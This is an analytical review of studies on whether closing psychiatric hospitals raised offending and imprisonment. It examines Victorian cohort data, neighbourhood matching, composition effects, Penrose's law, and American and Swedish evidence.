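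Wallace and colleagues could not find out which patients had died or left the country, whereas all the controls were alive and living in Victoria when the researchers matched them. A patient who died in 1980 counts as having no convictions after that date, while his control has another two decades in which to acquire one. The 1975 cohort had the most time to lose people in this way, so the figure for its patients is probably the most understated. Correcting for deaths would raise the 1975 figure and make the patients' increase across cohorts look smaller. This bias therefore cannot be hiding a rise in patients' offending relative to controls, and if anything the true odds ratio fell.

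The five-year count deals with much of this problem by giving every cohort the same follow-up. It is also a better way to study the effect of community care, because 72.7% of patients with a criminal record had their first conviction before their first contact with psychiatric services. If a man first entered care in 1995, early discharge from hospital cannot explain his 1988 burglary conviction. Hospital closures could have contributed only indirectly, for instance if a shortage of beds delayed a first admission that would have come sooner in the 1970s. Most of the lifetime figure is therefore weak evidence about community care. The five-year odds ratio rose slightly, from 4.6 to 5.1, a change that could easily be due to chance.

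The Camberwell researchers deducted time in hospital or prison, but neither count here does, so extra time at liberty would by itself have raised patients' convictions relative to their neighbours'. The group's earlier study of two cohorts included a check on this, and the result is a problem for the whole design. Between 1975 and 1985, the time spent in the community each year rose by 74 days among all patients admitted with schizophrenia, but by one day among those on their first admission.

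A gain of 74 days increases the average patient's time at liberty by at least a quarter, while a gain of one day increases it by about 0.3%. In its first decade, asylum closure mainly affected existing long-term patients, but the cohorts contain only new patients. The flat ratio between 1975 and 1985 therefore comes from comparing two groups who spent about equally long in hospital. The 1995 cohort is a better test because no asylums remained by then, but it also leaves out people who had spent years on long-stay wards before they closed.

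Mullen (2006), in *Schizophrenia and violence from correlations to preventive strategies*, doubts that those people were ever the danger. He recalls that the old hospitals were good at regimenting "the institutionalised and harmlessly dysfunctional", and that violent patients often ended up in prison then, as they do now. This is a plausible impression from a psychiatrist who knew those hospitals, but it cannot replace actual counts.

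The way offences were recorded could also have changed. Courts convicted 81.0% of the 757 patients who had ever been charged with an offence, compared with 92.2% of the charged controls. Counting charges instead of convictions would raise the overall odds ratio from 3.2 to about 3.9. If courts began sending more mentally ill defendants to treatment instead of convicting them between 1975 and 1995, the convictions would understate the rise in patients' offending. The two percentages combine all five cohorts, so we cannot tell from them whether that happened.

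### What matching on neighbourhood removes

Darrel Regier, director of research at the American Psychiatric Association, criticised the study's choice of controls. He told Psychiatric News that jury lists leave out homeless people and anyone hiding because of a crime, and that two people from the same neighbourhood may belong to different social classes. He also expected the gap to shrink if the study included private patients. The last objection is weaker in Victoria than in the United States, because only public services there provide compulsory treatment, and they handle nearly all emergencies, so most people with schizophrenia reach the public register at some point. Regier's criticisms mainly concern the size of the gap in a given year. They would undermine the comparison over time only if the way patients or controls were selected had changed between cohorts.

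Neighbourhood matching has another weakness that does bear on the trend. Mullen's 2006 article distinguishes confounders from mediators. A confounder independently raises the chances of both schizophrenia and violence, and researchers should usually control for it. A mediator results from the illness and then causes violence, so controlling for it hides part of the illness's effect. Mullen writes that social class can be both, and like Mulvey he thinks the illness pushes people into rougher districts.

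The same reasoning applies to hospital closure. Suppose a hospital closes and its patients move into cheap rooms in a rough part of town, where they offend more than they would have elsewhere. Comparing them with their new neighbours removes the district's effect on their offending, even though the closure led them to move there.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of people in an average district have a conviction and 10% in a poor one, and that patients are three times as likely as their neighbours to have one wherever they live. In the average district, 15% of patients would then have a conviction. If closure moves all of them to the poor district, their rate doubles to 30%, but the rate among their matched controls also doubles, from 5% to 10%. The ratio stays at 3, so the study would find no relative change even though closure had doubled the number of patients with convictions.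 Comparing the patients with the average district both before and after closure would show the ratio rising from 3 to 6.

In Victoria the controls' conviction rate nearly doubled, from 5.1% to 9.6%. Wallace and colleagues treat this as a rise in convictions across the general population, which probably explains much of it. But some of the increase could have come from later patients, and therefore their controls, living in worse districts. The paper does not say whether controls were matched to a patient's address at first contact or to a later one, by which time the patient would have had longer to drift into a worse district.

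*Schizophrenia and offending*, a study of Western Australia between 1985 and 1996, gives some idea of how large the effect of a district can be. The share of people with an arrest was almost five times as high in the most disadvantaged quarter of postcodes as in the least disadvantaged. The share with both an arrest and a diagnosis of schizophrenia rose about as steeply. But schizophrenia was twice as common in the most disadvantaged quarter, so the chance of arrest for a person with schizophrenia must have risen by a factor nearer two and a half. This estimate is rough because the researchers used the postcode where an arrest took place, and people get arrested away from home. A factor of this size could still hide a substantial effect of closure if many patients moved from better districts to worse ones. Such movement is less certain than Mullen suggests, as the Western Australian study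 also cites 1954 research in Connecticut that found no evidence of it.

Researchers can avoid the problem by not matching on neighbourhood. *Defining Optimal Post-prison Care for Those With Psychosis* describes a New South Wales study that matched each of 86,461 people with psychosis to two controls by age and sex alone. This keeps the effect of the district in the comparison, but it also leaves in differences in upbringing and class that have nothing to do with hospitals. Matching on birthplace is a reasonable compromise, because illness in adulthood cannot change where a person was born. Swedish researchers have instead compared patients with their siblings. The best approach for Victoria would have been to use two sets of controls, one from the patient's neighbourhood and one from the whole state, and see whether the results differed.

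The study's conclusions therefore go further than its evidence. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the impression of a link between community care and rising offending was understandable but "false". Mullen was more careful in his interview with Psychiatric News, saying that the study "does not demonstrate that there is no effect of deinstitutionalization". He said it showed that neither deinstitutionalization nor alcohol and drugs, which had become much more common among the later patients, was the whole explanation for the link between schizophrenia and crime. The data support that weaker claim. The gap was already large in 1975, when the asylums were open, so their closure cannot have created it.

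Mullen also concedes in his 2006 article that Victoria properly funded its new community services, and that a poorly funded closure might have turned out differently. South Korea may be an example. According to the review *Transition of Mental Health Services from Institutional to Community-Based Care Abroad*, Kim and Sohn (2023) found that crime rates among Koreans with paranoid schizophrenia rose and then fell after a 2016 law reduced admissions and beds. They found no significant effect on murder, and suggested that underdeveloped community services might explain the link with other crime.

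### Crimes against patients in the same state

A flat odds ratio would mean little if this kind of comparison could not detect a change. *A case-linkage study of crime victimisation in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* (Short, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence that it can. The researchers used Victoria's psychiatric register and police database to study patients as victims of crime. They compared people first diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related psychosis in one of seven years between 1975 and 2005 with people of the same age from the electoral roll.

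Among patients in the 1975 cohort, 15.3% had a police record as the victim of a crime. The figure had risen to about 37% by the 1995 cohort and then levelled off, at 37.4% in the 2005 cohort. Among controls, it stayed between 40% and 45% throughout. The difference narrowed in relative terms, with the patients' figure rising from just over a third of the controls' to about nine-tenths of it, and in absolute terms, from at least 25 percentage points to at most 8.

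Short and colleagues offer three explanations. First, patients who would once have lived in hospital were now exposed to thieves and attackers outside. Second, hospital staff had rarely called the police when someone attacked a patient on a ward, so earlier incidents went unrecorded. Third, from the 1980s the police worked harder to improve relations with vulnerable people, which may have made patients more willing to report crimes. The first explanation concerns exposure, and the other two concern the recording probability.

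The rise stopped at about the time the closures finished. The researchers think this timing supports the first explanation, but it fits the second just as well. Once patients were living outside hospital, where people call the police, the move could not raise their recorded offending any further.

The type of crime may also help to explain the trend. The rising figures cover all offences, and over the whole study far more patients were recorded as victims of non-violent crime (25%) than of violent crime (10.1%). People living on a ward have no home to be burgled and probably no car to be stolen, so part of the increase may have occurred because patients now owned things. Insurance may also affect the figures, because people report thefts when their insurers require it, and Short and colleagues suggest that patients are less likely to be insured. This could be why the patients' overall figure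 stayed below the controls' even though patients were more often victims of recorded violence.

These are lifetime figures, so the period that the police records cover matters a great deal. Short and colleagues do not say when the police began recording victims, only that the accuracy and completeness of the databases limit interpretation of the results. A late start alone would not produce the contrast, because the controls were born in the same years as the patients and would have lost the same years of records. Combined with deaths, however, a late start could produce some of the contrast. A patient from the 1975 cohort who died before the police began recording victims could never appear in the figures, whereas the controls came from an electoral roll from which officials remove dead people every month. The researchers looked up patients' deaths but do not describe correcting the trend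 for them.

If missing patients explained the whole rise, the surviving patients from 1975 would have had the same 37.4% chance of a record as the patients from 2005. To bring the 1975 cohort's figure down to 15.3%, about 59% of its members would have had to die or leave the state before they could enter the records. That seems far too many, so most of the rise must have another cause, though missing patients may well account for some of it.

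Short and colleagues detected a change in crimes against patients, but they did not match on neighbourhood, so their result does not show that a comparison with matched neighbours would have detected a change in crimes by patients. If closure moved patients into rougher districts, extra crimes against them would show up in a comparison with the state as a whole, while extra crimes by them would partly disappear in a comparison with their new neighbours. The two Victorian studies' results would then differ because the studies used different controls. Short and colleagues also obtained the offending histories of both their groups, so researchers could fairly easily repeat the conviction comparison with those controls to see how much the neighbourhood matching had removed.

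### A gap that exists before admission

Studies that follow patients only after they leave hospital can make it look as though the hospital, or the discharge, led to the offending. *More symptoms, less crime* (Sarno and Kaltiala, 2026) avoids this by also counting earlier offences. The Finnish study followed 289 people who entered a secure psychiatric unit for adolescents in Tampere between 2003 and 2019, and compared them with 1,149 controls of the same sex, birth year and birthplace.

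By the end of the year of admission, 22.1% of the patients already had a criminal record, compared with 1.0% of the controls. In the years that followed, 42.6% of the patients and 8.4% of the controls received a sentence. The hazard ratio was 6.67 (95% confidence interval 5.10 to 8.72), which means that at any point in the follow-up a patient who had not yet offended was almost seven times as likely as a similar control to do so. The earlier figures show that the patients differed from other teenagers before treatment could have had much effect, so the later gap alone is not grounds for blaming the unit for releasing dangerous teenagers or making them worse. A difference was inevitable because the unit is for violent young people with severe mental disorders, and about four in five of its patients had a known history of violence or crime when admitted.

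Neither the relative nor the absolute gap between patients and controls shows what the unit did, because the periods before and after differ so much. Patients were about 21 times as likely as controls to have a record by the end of the admission year and only 5 times as likely to receive a sentence afterwards, while the absolute gap grew from 21 to 34 percentage points. Taken alone, the relative figures would suggest that the unit succeeded and the absolute figures that it failed. The age of criminal responsibility in Finland is 15, and half the patients arrived before they were fifteen and a half, so most of them and their controls had had very little time to acquire a record. The follow-up lasted up to 18 years, long enough for many controls to start driving, and nearly 60% of the controls who offended had committed a traffic offence.

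The Finnish registers also gave only the year of each sentence. Sarno and Kaltiala counted every sentence from the admission year as part of a patient's past, including any for offences committed after admission, which probably inflates the 22.1% slightly. The age limit has the opposite effect, because violence by a fourteen-year-old leaves no criminal record.

Among the patients, those with more severe symptoms later offended less. After adjustment for criminal history, diagnosis and other factors, a score 20 points higher on a symptom scale from 18 to 126 was associated with about a third less risk. Sarno and Kaltiala suggest that violence caused by psychosis responds better to treatment, and that very ill people are less able to plan and carry out crimes. They also point out that the most ill patients often move into supported housing, where staff supervise them every day. If supervision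 explains the lower risk, these patients might offend much more in their own flats, and comparing them with controls who live without staff cannot show whether they would.

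## Changes in who belongs to the group

Each Victorian cohort contained different people, so some of the rise in patients' convictions could be a composition effect. Psychiatric services may have begun to see more people who were already in trouble with the police. A researcher who knows how the group's make-up changed can estimate the size of this effect.

The usual method comes from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. Demographers have the same problem with death rates, since a town's death rate goes up when pensioners move in, even if nobody's health gets worse. Write *R* for the group's average rate, *p_g* for the share of the group that belongs to subgroup *g*, and *r_g* for that subgroup's own rate. Between dates 1 and 2,

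**R₂ − R₁ = Σ (p_g2 − p_g1) × (r_g1 + r_g2)/2 + Σ (r_g2 − r_g1) × (p_g1 + p_g2)/2**

The first sum is the part of the change due to changed shares, and the second is the part due to changed rates within subgroups.

Suppose a quarter of a hospital's discharged patients have an arrest record in one year, and half do ten years later. Over that time, new arrests per 100 patients a year rise from 4 to 6 among those without a record and from 20 to 24 among those with one. The average rises from 8 to 15. The new mix of patients would have added 4 arrests at the old rates and 4.5 at the new ones. Kitagawa's formula takes the midpoint, so the change in mix accounts for 0.25 × (22 − 5) = 4.25 of the 7 extra arrests. The changed rates, weighted by each group's average share of patients, account for the remaining 2 × 0.625 + 4 × 0.375 = 2.75.

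Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, give a version of this decomposition for averages that change continuously. The composition part is positive when the subgroups with the highest rates grow fastest. The same arithmetic works for crash rates when cars start driving on a different mix of roads.

The two parts add up to the whole change whichever subgroups the analyst picks, so the fact that they add up is not evidence that she picked sensible ones.

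### New York patients with arrest records

American researchers came to suspect a composition effect because their studies disagreed. Jacoby's *Dangerousness of the Mentally Ill* reviews seven studies of discharged patients published between 1922 and 1967. The early studies mostly found that police arrested former patients less often than the public, while the later ones found higher arrest rates among former patients for at least some violent crimes.

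*Explaining the increased arrest rate among mental patients* (Steadman, Cocozza and Melick, 1978) compared nearly 2,000 patients released from New York's psychiatric centres in 1968 and nearly 2,000 released in 1975 with 5,000 patients from about 25 years earlier. Both recent groups had arrest rates well above the public's, mainly because so many of the patients already had an arrest record when they entered hospital. Age and diagnosis also predicted later arrests. According to figures from that research quoted in *The Impact of State Mental Hospital Deinstitutionalization on United States Prison Populations* (Steadman, Monahan and colleagues, 1984), 15% of men admitted in 1947 had a prior arrest, compared with 32% in 1968 and 40% in 1975.

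These shares matter only if patients with and without a record differ in how often police arrest them later. *Interpreting the Relative Recidivism Rates of Offenders and Mental Patients* (Ribner and Steadman, 1979) reports that the New York research found patients with no record were no more likely than the public to be arrested after release, and that the risk rose with the number of earlier arrests. Ribner and Steadman's own study followed patients for 18 months after their release to Albany County. The arrest rate was 77.9 per 1,000 for those released in 1968 and 111.2 for those released in 1975, compared with 27.5 and 32.5 for the general population.

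These figures allow a rough decomposition of the increase. If Albany's men resembled the state's, and few of the women had a record, then about 21% of the 1968 patients and 30% of the 1975 patients had one. If patients without a record had the public's arrest rate, those with a record must have had rates of about 263 per 1,000 in 1968 and 296 in 1975. By Kitagawa's formula, the change in composition then accounts for about 21 of the 33 extra arrests per 1,000. The county released only 307 patients in the first year and 204 in the second, so the whole increase could be due to chance. But the calculation shows that a modest change in who is in the group can produce most of a rise this size.

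Sorting people into kinds by arrest record is a problem because a record depends on the police as well as on the man. In the six states that Steadman and colleagues studied, the rate of serious crimes reported to the FBI more than doubled between 1968 and 1978, from 2,614 to 5,900 per 100,000 people. When police make more arrests, more men of every kind acquire a record, including men who would have had none in 1947 for the same behaviour. The share of patients with a record can then rise even if hospitals admit the same kind of men as before, and the formula will count some of the change in policing as a change in patients.

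The 1947 baseline may be too high. The 5,000 earlier patients are probably the 5,354 discharged men whose fingerprints two New York researchers, Brill and Malzberg, traced in the state's files. Jacoby notes that men with a suspected history of antisocial behaviour were more likely to be fingerprinted. If the 15% describes those men, the true share in 1947 was lower and the increase since then was larger.

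The trend extended beyond New York. Steadman and colleagues drew random samples of men entering state mental hospitals in six states, 2,376 in all, and found that the share with a prior arrest rose from 38.2% in 1968 to 55.6% in 1978. Their average age fell from 39.1 to 33.3, and among those with a record, the share arrested for a crime against a person rose from 43.2% to 60.0%. Minor offences such as public drunkenness became less common in their histories. A general increase in petty arrests would have made these offences more common, so this is fairly good evidence that hospitals were admitting different kinds of men.

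The reason for this change is harder to identify. Over the same decade the number of patients in these hospitals fell by 61.6%, mostly because hospitals shortened stays, while male admissions fell by only 9.0%. Steadman and colleagues point to stricter commitment laws, which from the late 1960s increasingly required evidence that a patient was dangerous. Jacoby describes a shift of patients to community centres and clinics, as the share of all episodes of psychiatric care handled by state and county hospitals fell from half in 1955 to a quarter in 1968. If the calmer patients were the easiest to treat elsewhere, those left in state hospitals would have been a more disruptive group.

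Comparisons between states give mixed evidence on whether emptying the hospitals raised the share of admissions with a prior arrest. The share fell in Iowa, the state that emptied its hospitals least, which suggests that emptying them drove the trend. But it rose by only 6.6 points in Massachusetts, which emptied its hospitals most, compared with 32.5 points in California. The Massachusetts change was not statistically significant.

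### Drug and alcohol misuse in Victoria

In Victoria, substance misuse was the obvious candidate for a composition effect. Wallace and colleagues found a known drug or alcohol problem in 8.3% of the 1975 patients and 26.1% of the 1995 patients. Across all five cohorts, 68.1% of patients with a known problem had a conviction at some point in their lives, compared with 11.7% of the others.

With those two conviction rates held fixed, the change in shares predicts the following:

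**1975: 0.083 × 68.1% + 0.917 × 11.7% = 16.4%**

**1995: 0.261 × 68.1% + 0.739 × 11.7% = 26.4%**

The observed figures were 14.8% and 25.0%, a rise of 10.2 percentage points. The predicted rise was 10.0 points, so the entire increase in patients' convictions appears to have come from the growing share who misused drugs or alcohol.

Figures for the separate cohorts seem to confirm this. Patients with known misuse accounted for 37% of offending in the 1975 cohort and 69% in the 1995 cohort. If these are shares of the patients with a conviction, then in each cohort about 66% of patients with known misuse had a conviction, compared with just over 10% of the rest. Composition then accounts for 9.9 of the 10.2 points under Kitagawa's formula.

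The result is much weaker than it looks because of how the researchers decided who had a substance problem. They were sensibly concerned that clinicians do not always ask about drugs or record the answer, so they counted a patient as having a known problem if the psychiatric register contained a diagnosis of substance misuse or the police database contained a conviction for a substance-related offence, which included being drunk and disorderly. Of the 502 patients with a known problem, 175 qualified only through a conviction, so all 175 have a conviction by definition. A man whose only offence was being drunk and disorderly in 1983 is counted both as a substance misuser and as evidence that substance misusers get convicted.

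Classifying patients by diagnosis alone removes the circularity, and the paper's counts make this possible. Of the 502 patients, 342 (68.1%) had a conviction. Taking away the 175 leaves 327 patients with a diagnosis, of whom 167 (51.1%) had a conviction. Of the 2,359 patients with no known problem, 276 (11.7%) had a conviction. Adding the 175 gives 2,534 patients without a diagnosis, of whom 451 (17.8%) had a conviction. Together, the two new groups include 618 patients with a conviction, or 21.6% of all 2,861, which matches the paper's overall figure.

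| Who counts as misusing drugs or alcohol | Share of patients, 1975 → 1995 | Conviction rate with / without misuse | Rise predicted from changed shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a diagnosis or a substance conviction | 8.3% → 26.1% | 68.1% / 11.7% | 10.0 points |
| Patients with a diagnosis | 3.8% → 19.0% | 51.1% / 17.8% | 5.1 points |

Under the second definition, changes in who belongs to the group account for about half of the 10.2 points. The other half must come from higher conviction rates among patients with the same diagnosis status.

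Even half of the rise may be too much to attribute to composition, because 51.1% and 17.8% are averages over all five cohorts. If the 37% and 69% are again shares of convicted patients, the conviction rate rose from roughly 26% in the 1975 cohort to 53% in the 1995 cohort among patients with a diagnosis, and from 14% to 18% among the others. With these separate rates, the formula gives a composition effect of only about 3.5 points. However, a cohort of average size would have had only about 22 patients with a diagnosis in 1975, so two or three more convictions among them would noticeably change the result. Composition seems to account for between a third and a half of the rise.

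Diagnoses, too, appear in the register only if clinicians record them, and the probability of that can change. Suppose that 19% of patients misused drugs or alcohol in both cohorts, but that clinicians recorded it for one in five of them in 1975 and for all of them in 1995. The register would show 3.8% and 19.0%, as it does, even though the make-up of the group had not changed. The 5 points would then come entirely from better note-taking. Misuse probably did become more common in Victoria, but nobody can tell from the register how much of the fivefold increase in diagnoses was real.

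As clinicians identify more of the drug users among their patients, fewer undetected users remain in the group with no known misuse, so that group should appear steadily more law-abiding relative to matched controls. The gap narrowed between 1975 and 1995. In 1975, 5.3% of patients with no known misuse had a conviction for violence, compared with 1.1% of all matched controls, an odds ratio of 5.2 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 13.9). In 1995 the figures were 4.4% and 2.8%, an odds ratio of 1.6 (0.9 to 2.6).

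Wallace and colleagues warn against concluding from the later cohort alone that schizophrenia without substance misuse carries no extra risk of violence. They argue that schizophrenia itself makes substance misuse more likely, so the two are not independent causes. The way people were sorted into groups is another reason for caution, because more drug convictions would have moved offenders out of the "no known misuse" group even if no one's behaviour had changed.

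### When the policy changes the mix

When a change in composition explains part of a rise in convictions, the policy may have caused that change. If patients in Victoria took up drugs because they now lived in rented rooms instead of on wards, the increase in misuse was one of the effects of closing the hospitals. Suppose composition accounts for 5 points of the rise in convictions, and two-fifths of the increase in misuse happened because patients were living outside hospital. Closure would then have added 2 points through drugs. A researcher who adjusted for misuse would remove all 5 points and report that closure had no effect through drugs. This is the same mistake as matching patients to neighbours in the districts where closure had sent them.

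We have to adjust for drug history to find out whether a patient with a given history was more likely to offend in 1995 than in 1975. But an estimate of the effect of closing the hospitals should adjust only for things that closure could not have changed, which rules out drug history.

Timing can help here, as it did with convictions, because early discharge can explain only drug use that began after a patient's first contact with psychiatric services. Adjusting the conviction rate only for misuse at first contact would therefore leave in most of the effect that closure had through drugs. Wallace and colleagues do not divide misuse by date, but they report that the share of controls with a substance-related conviction rose from 0.2% to 3.3%, while among patients it rose from 4.9% to 12.9%. The 0.2% is about one person, so the ratio between the controls' two figures is unreliable, but the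 increase suggests that drug use or drug policing was growing across Victoria for reasons unconnected with hospitals. Closure therefore probably explains only part of the rise in misuse among patients.

In New York the policy may have changed the group more directly, by deciding who got into hospital at all. Adjusting for earlier characteristics does not solve that problem. In another invented example, 400 of 1,000 mentally ill men have an arrest record. Police make 20 arrests a year per 100 men with a record and 3 per 100 men without one. At first the state hospitals treat all 1,000, and their former patients have 9.8 arrests per 100 a year. Then a new law restricts admission to 500 men, of whom 350 have a record. The rate among former state patients rises to 14.9. Nobody's behaviour has changed, so total arrests among the 1,000 men stay at 98 a year.

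A decomposition by arrest record correctly assigns the whole jump to composition. But suppose the law also does harm. The hospitals turn away 450 men without a record, and their rate rises from 3 arrests per 100 to 5 because they go untreated. Total arrests rise from 98 to 107. The rate among state hospital patients is still 14.9, and the decomposition still attributes the entire increase to composition. Neither includes the nine extra arrests, because the men involved no longer belong to the group. To find those arrests, a researcher would have to follow everyone the hospitals would have admitted under the old law, including those they turned away.

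## Comparing countries and periods with different numbers of hospital beds

National prison totals count everyone sent to prison, including people whom hospitals turned away. Comparing whole countries, or one country in different decades, therefore avoids the problem of changes in who becomes a patient. But totals don't identify individuals, so it is hard to tell which people account for a difference between places with many psychiatric beds and places with few.

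### Penrose's law

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, made the first such comparison in *Mental Disease and Crime* (1939). He found that, among 18 European countries, those with more mental hospital beds had fewer prisoners. They also had fewer deaths from murder, according to *Penrose's law revisited*. Penrose argued that a society could reduce serious crime and imprisonment by adding beds.

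Researchers now call the inverse relation between the numbers of hospital beds and prisoners Penrose's law. They usually explain it by transinstitutionalisation, the movement of people from one kind of institution to another. Someone who cannot get a hospital bed may go untreated and commit an offence that a stay in hospital would have prevented, in which case closing beds adds to crime. Or a court may imprison him for something that would once have put him in hospital, so that the number of prisoners rises without any change in how people behave.

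Penrose's figures can't establish either kind of movement. The number of people in prison equals the number whom courts send there each year multiplied by the average time served in years. If country A has 300 psychiatric beds and 60 prisoners per 100,000 people, and country B has 100 beds and 160 prisoners, longer sentences could account for the entire difference in prisoners. This would be the case if both countries imprisoned 60 people per 100,000 each year, for an average of one year in A and two years and eight months in B. B's 200 missing patients may then be living with their families, but the figures would be the same if half of them were in prison.

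Researchers can also make the opposite error and miss a shift from hospitals to prisons because the prison population stayed flat. This could happen if a country closed its hospitals and imprisoned thousands of former patients, but stopped imprisoning people for drunkenness in the same years.

Later comparisons between countries have not settled the matter. *Psychiatric Hospital Bed Numbers and Prison Population Sizes in 26 European Countries* reports an average correlation of −0.35 between beds and prisoners from 1993 to 2011, but the association did not persist in a model that adjusted for socioeconomic conditions. Large and Nielssen, in *The Penrose hypothesis in 2004*, analysed 158 countries. They found no relation in rich countries, while poorer countries with more psychiatric beds also had more prisoners, the opposite of Penrose's finding. A likely reason, given in *Changes in the Provision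 of Institutionalized Mental Health Care in Post-Communist Countries*, is that the poorest states cannot afford much of either institution. If wealth can create a positive correlation between beds and prisoners, other differences between countries could create a negative one.

The 2025 review *How many psychiatric beds are needed—and for what?* still describes the findings as inconclusive. It also notes that many countries have added secure forensic places and supervised housing since 1990. A study that covers only prisons will miss former patients who moved to these settings.

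### Former patients in American prisons

Records of individuals are better suited to the question. Steadman and colleagues, whose 1984 study found that a growing share of men admitted to mental hospitals in six states had arrest records, also examined 3,897 male prisoners in the same states. They checked whether the share of prisoners who had previously been in a mental hospital rose between 1968 and 1978. The share fell in New York, Arizona and Massachusetts, and the researchers concluded that there was little evidence that emptying the hospitals had added much to the prison population.

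Harcourt (2011), in *An Institutionalization Effect*, reports a different result when the prisoners in all six states are added together. The number with a history of hospital treatment in 1978 was more than 50% higher than expected from the growth in the prison population. The results differ because the states split evenly when each is counted once, but adding up the men gives large states more weight.

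Even the higher figure could come from the growing share of offenders among hospital admissions. A burglar who spent a month in hospital in 1974 and went to prison in 1977 counts as a former patient, though in an earlier decade he might have gone to prison without ever seeing a psychiatrist. Former patients can therefore become more common in prison even if prisons don't take in more people who would once have been long-stay patients.

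The most careful estimate of movement from hospital to prison is in *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill* (Raphael and Stoll, 2013). They used census data to check whether the groups that lost the most hospital patients, defined by state, sex, race and age, gained the most prisoners. They found no such movement in any demographic group between 1950 and 1980. Between 1980 and 2000 they found a significant amount, and attributed 4–7% of the growth in incarceration to deinstitutionalisation.

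A set of slides on the work, *Assessing the contribution of the deinstitutionalization of the mentally ill* (Raphael and Stoll, 2016), includes a calculation of the most that hospital closures could have contributed to the growth in incarceration. In 1980, American prisons and jails held 326 of every 100,000 adults aged 18 to 64. By 2000, prisons, jails and the few remaining hospitals together held 1,309. If every hospital place lost since 1980 had led to one more inmate, the figure without closures would have been 1,180, and closures would explain 129 of the 983 extra inmates per 100,000, or 13%. If only half the lost places had done so, the share would be about 6.6%, and if only a quarter had, about 3.3%. The estimate of 4–7% therefore means that for every hundred places lost, between 25 and 50 people ended up in prison who would otherwise have been in hospital.

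The limit is low because hospitals had already lost most of their patients by 1980, whereas 92% of the growth in incarceration between 1950 and 2000 came after that year. The mismatch is especially large for black men, whose rate of confinement rose by at least 2,100 per 100,000 in every age group, though no age group had started with more than 488 hospital patients per 100,000.

The same estimate is much larger as a share of mentally ill prisoners. It implies 40,000 to 72,000 additional inmates in 2000, or 14–26% of the roughly 277,000 inmates with a severe mental illness. The hospitals therefore explain little of why America has so many prisoners, but they still matter to an official who runs the psychiatric wing of a jail.

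Raphael and Stoll suggest that the early and late closures differed because hospitals first discharged the patients who were least likely to end up in prison. Sentencing also became harsher, so a man who stole to live after his discharge was more likely to go to prison in 1990 than in 1965. That would increase the movement from hospitals to prisons even if former patients behaved the same way. According to the slides, causation may also run the other way, since a state that spends more on prisons has less left for hospitals. The evidence is also about groups, so if fewer white men in their thirties in Ohio were in hospital and more were in prison, these could be different men.

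These comparisons don't establish what would happen if hospitals reopened. Prins (2011) reviewed the arguments on both sides and concluded that merely adding state hospital beds would probably not reduce the number of seriously ill people in prisons and jails. Many of these people might never have qualified for a long-stay bed.

### Total confinement and homicide

Harcourt, a law professor, instead added together the rates of confinement in mental hospitals and prisons. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States held more than 600 of every 100,000 adults in mental hospitals and comparatively few in prison. By 2001 this had reversed. His earlier paper, *From the Asylum to the Prison*, described the combined rate as a mirror image of the national homicide rate. The 2011 article also counts private hospitals and other institutions, and puts the peak at 760 per 100,000 adults in 1955.

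Two national trends that mirror each other are very weak evidence, so Harcourt then tested the relation with annual data from the 50 states between 1934 and 2001. His model removes each state's usual level of homicide and any change that affected all states in the same year. It also adjusts for age, race, urbanisation, income, police numbers and executions. It therefore tests whether homicide fell further in states where confinement rose more. On average, confining another 100 people per 100,000 adults was associated with 3.5% fewer homicides the following year (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 6.6%).

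Harcourt stresses that the result is statistically significant only when he combines hospitals and prisons. He thinks this explains why earlier researchers had found no effect of imprisonment on violence before the 1990s. But the coefficient is almost the same in each case, at −0.036 for hospitals alone, −0.041 for prisons alone and −0.036 for both together. Combining them mainly makes the estimate more precise, so the data do not support the claim that neither institution matters on its own. The result also stopped being significant when Harcourt gave small states the same weight as large ones, although the estimate hardly changed.

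The estimate implies a fairly modest role for the hospitals. If it applies equally to patients and prisoners, closing every mental hospital open in 1955 would have raised the homicide rate by about 25%, with a range from 2% to 52%. The American rate was 4.5 per 100,000 people in the mid-1950s, so closure would have raised it to about 5.6. It actually reached 10 by the mid-1970s, when many patients were still in hospital.

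Homicide is a good outcome to study because few killings go unrecorded, even if lesser assaults do. However, the homicide rate does not show who killed the victims. Harcourt thinks the main explanation may be that people in hospitals and prisons are unusually likely to become *victims* when they are free. He cites research in which people with serious mental illness suffered violent crime at 11 times the general rate, and a study in which 44% of murder victims had a criminal history. If he is right, closing hospitals led to deaths mainly by exposing patients to other people's violence, which fits the rise in recorded crimes against patients in Victoria.

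E. Fuller Torrey, the American psychiatrist who founded the Treatment Advocacy Center, has long argued that deinstitutionalisation increased violence because states discharged people with severe mental illness without making sure they stayed in treatment. A link between confinement and homicide seems to support him, but it doesn't if the patients were the ones being killed. The rise in arrests among discharged patients is also weak evidence, since in New York much of it came from hospitals admitting more men who already had a record. Raphael and Stoll also found no movement from hospitals into prison between 1950 and 1980, when hospitals emptied fastest and homicide doubled. But killers make up such a small part of the prison population that a census might not show a real increase in their number.

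Torrey claims that untreated psychosis causes violence, but the number of beds is a poor measure of treatment, because a country can treat people well at home or badly in hospital. Comparisons of bed numbers could therefore fail to find any effect even if he is right.

### Sweden, 1972 to 2009

The largest study to connect bed use with patients' own crimes is Swedish. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2014), in *Violent crime, suicide, and premature mortality in patients with schizophrenia*, used 38 years of national register data to follow 24,297 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. They compared each patient with 20 people of the same age and sex from the general population, and did the same for 26,357 of the patients' siblings who had no such disorder.

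Siblings share much of a patient's upbringing and about half of his genes. If hard times or heavy drinking made such families more violent over the years, the siblings' convictions should rise too. Swedish courts also convict people regardless of mental illness, so a patient sent to a secure hospital still appears in the crime register. This largely removes one worry about the Victorian figures, where courts convicted a smaller share of charged patients than of charged neighbours.

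Per 10,000 person-years, 129 patients had a violent conviction, compared with 27 siblings and 20 people in the general population. After adjustment, patients had 7.4 times the general population's odds of a violent conviction, and siblings had 1.8 times. Dividing the two odds ratios gives 4.2, the excess among patients that family background does not explain.

That excess grew by an average of 1.1% for each later year of diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.2%). Compounded from 1973 to 2009, that is an increase of nearly half, though the interval allows for anything from a 4% increase to more than a doubling. Violence among the siblings hardly changed relative to the general population. So the Swedish patients became more likely to be convicted of violence, relative to other people, whereas in Victoria the ratio showed no clear trend.

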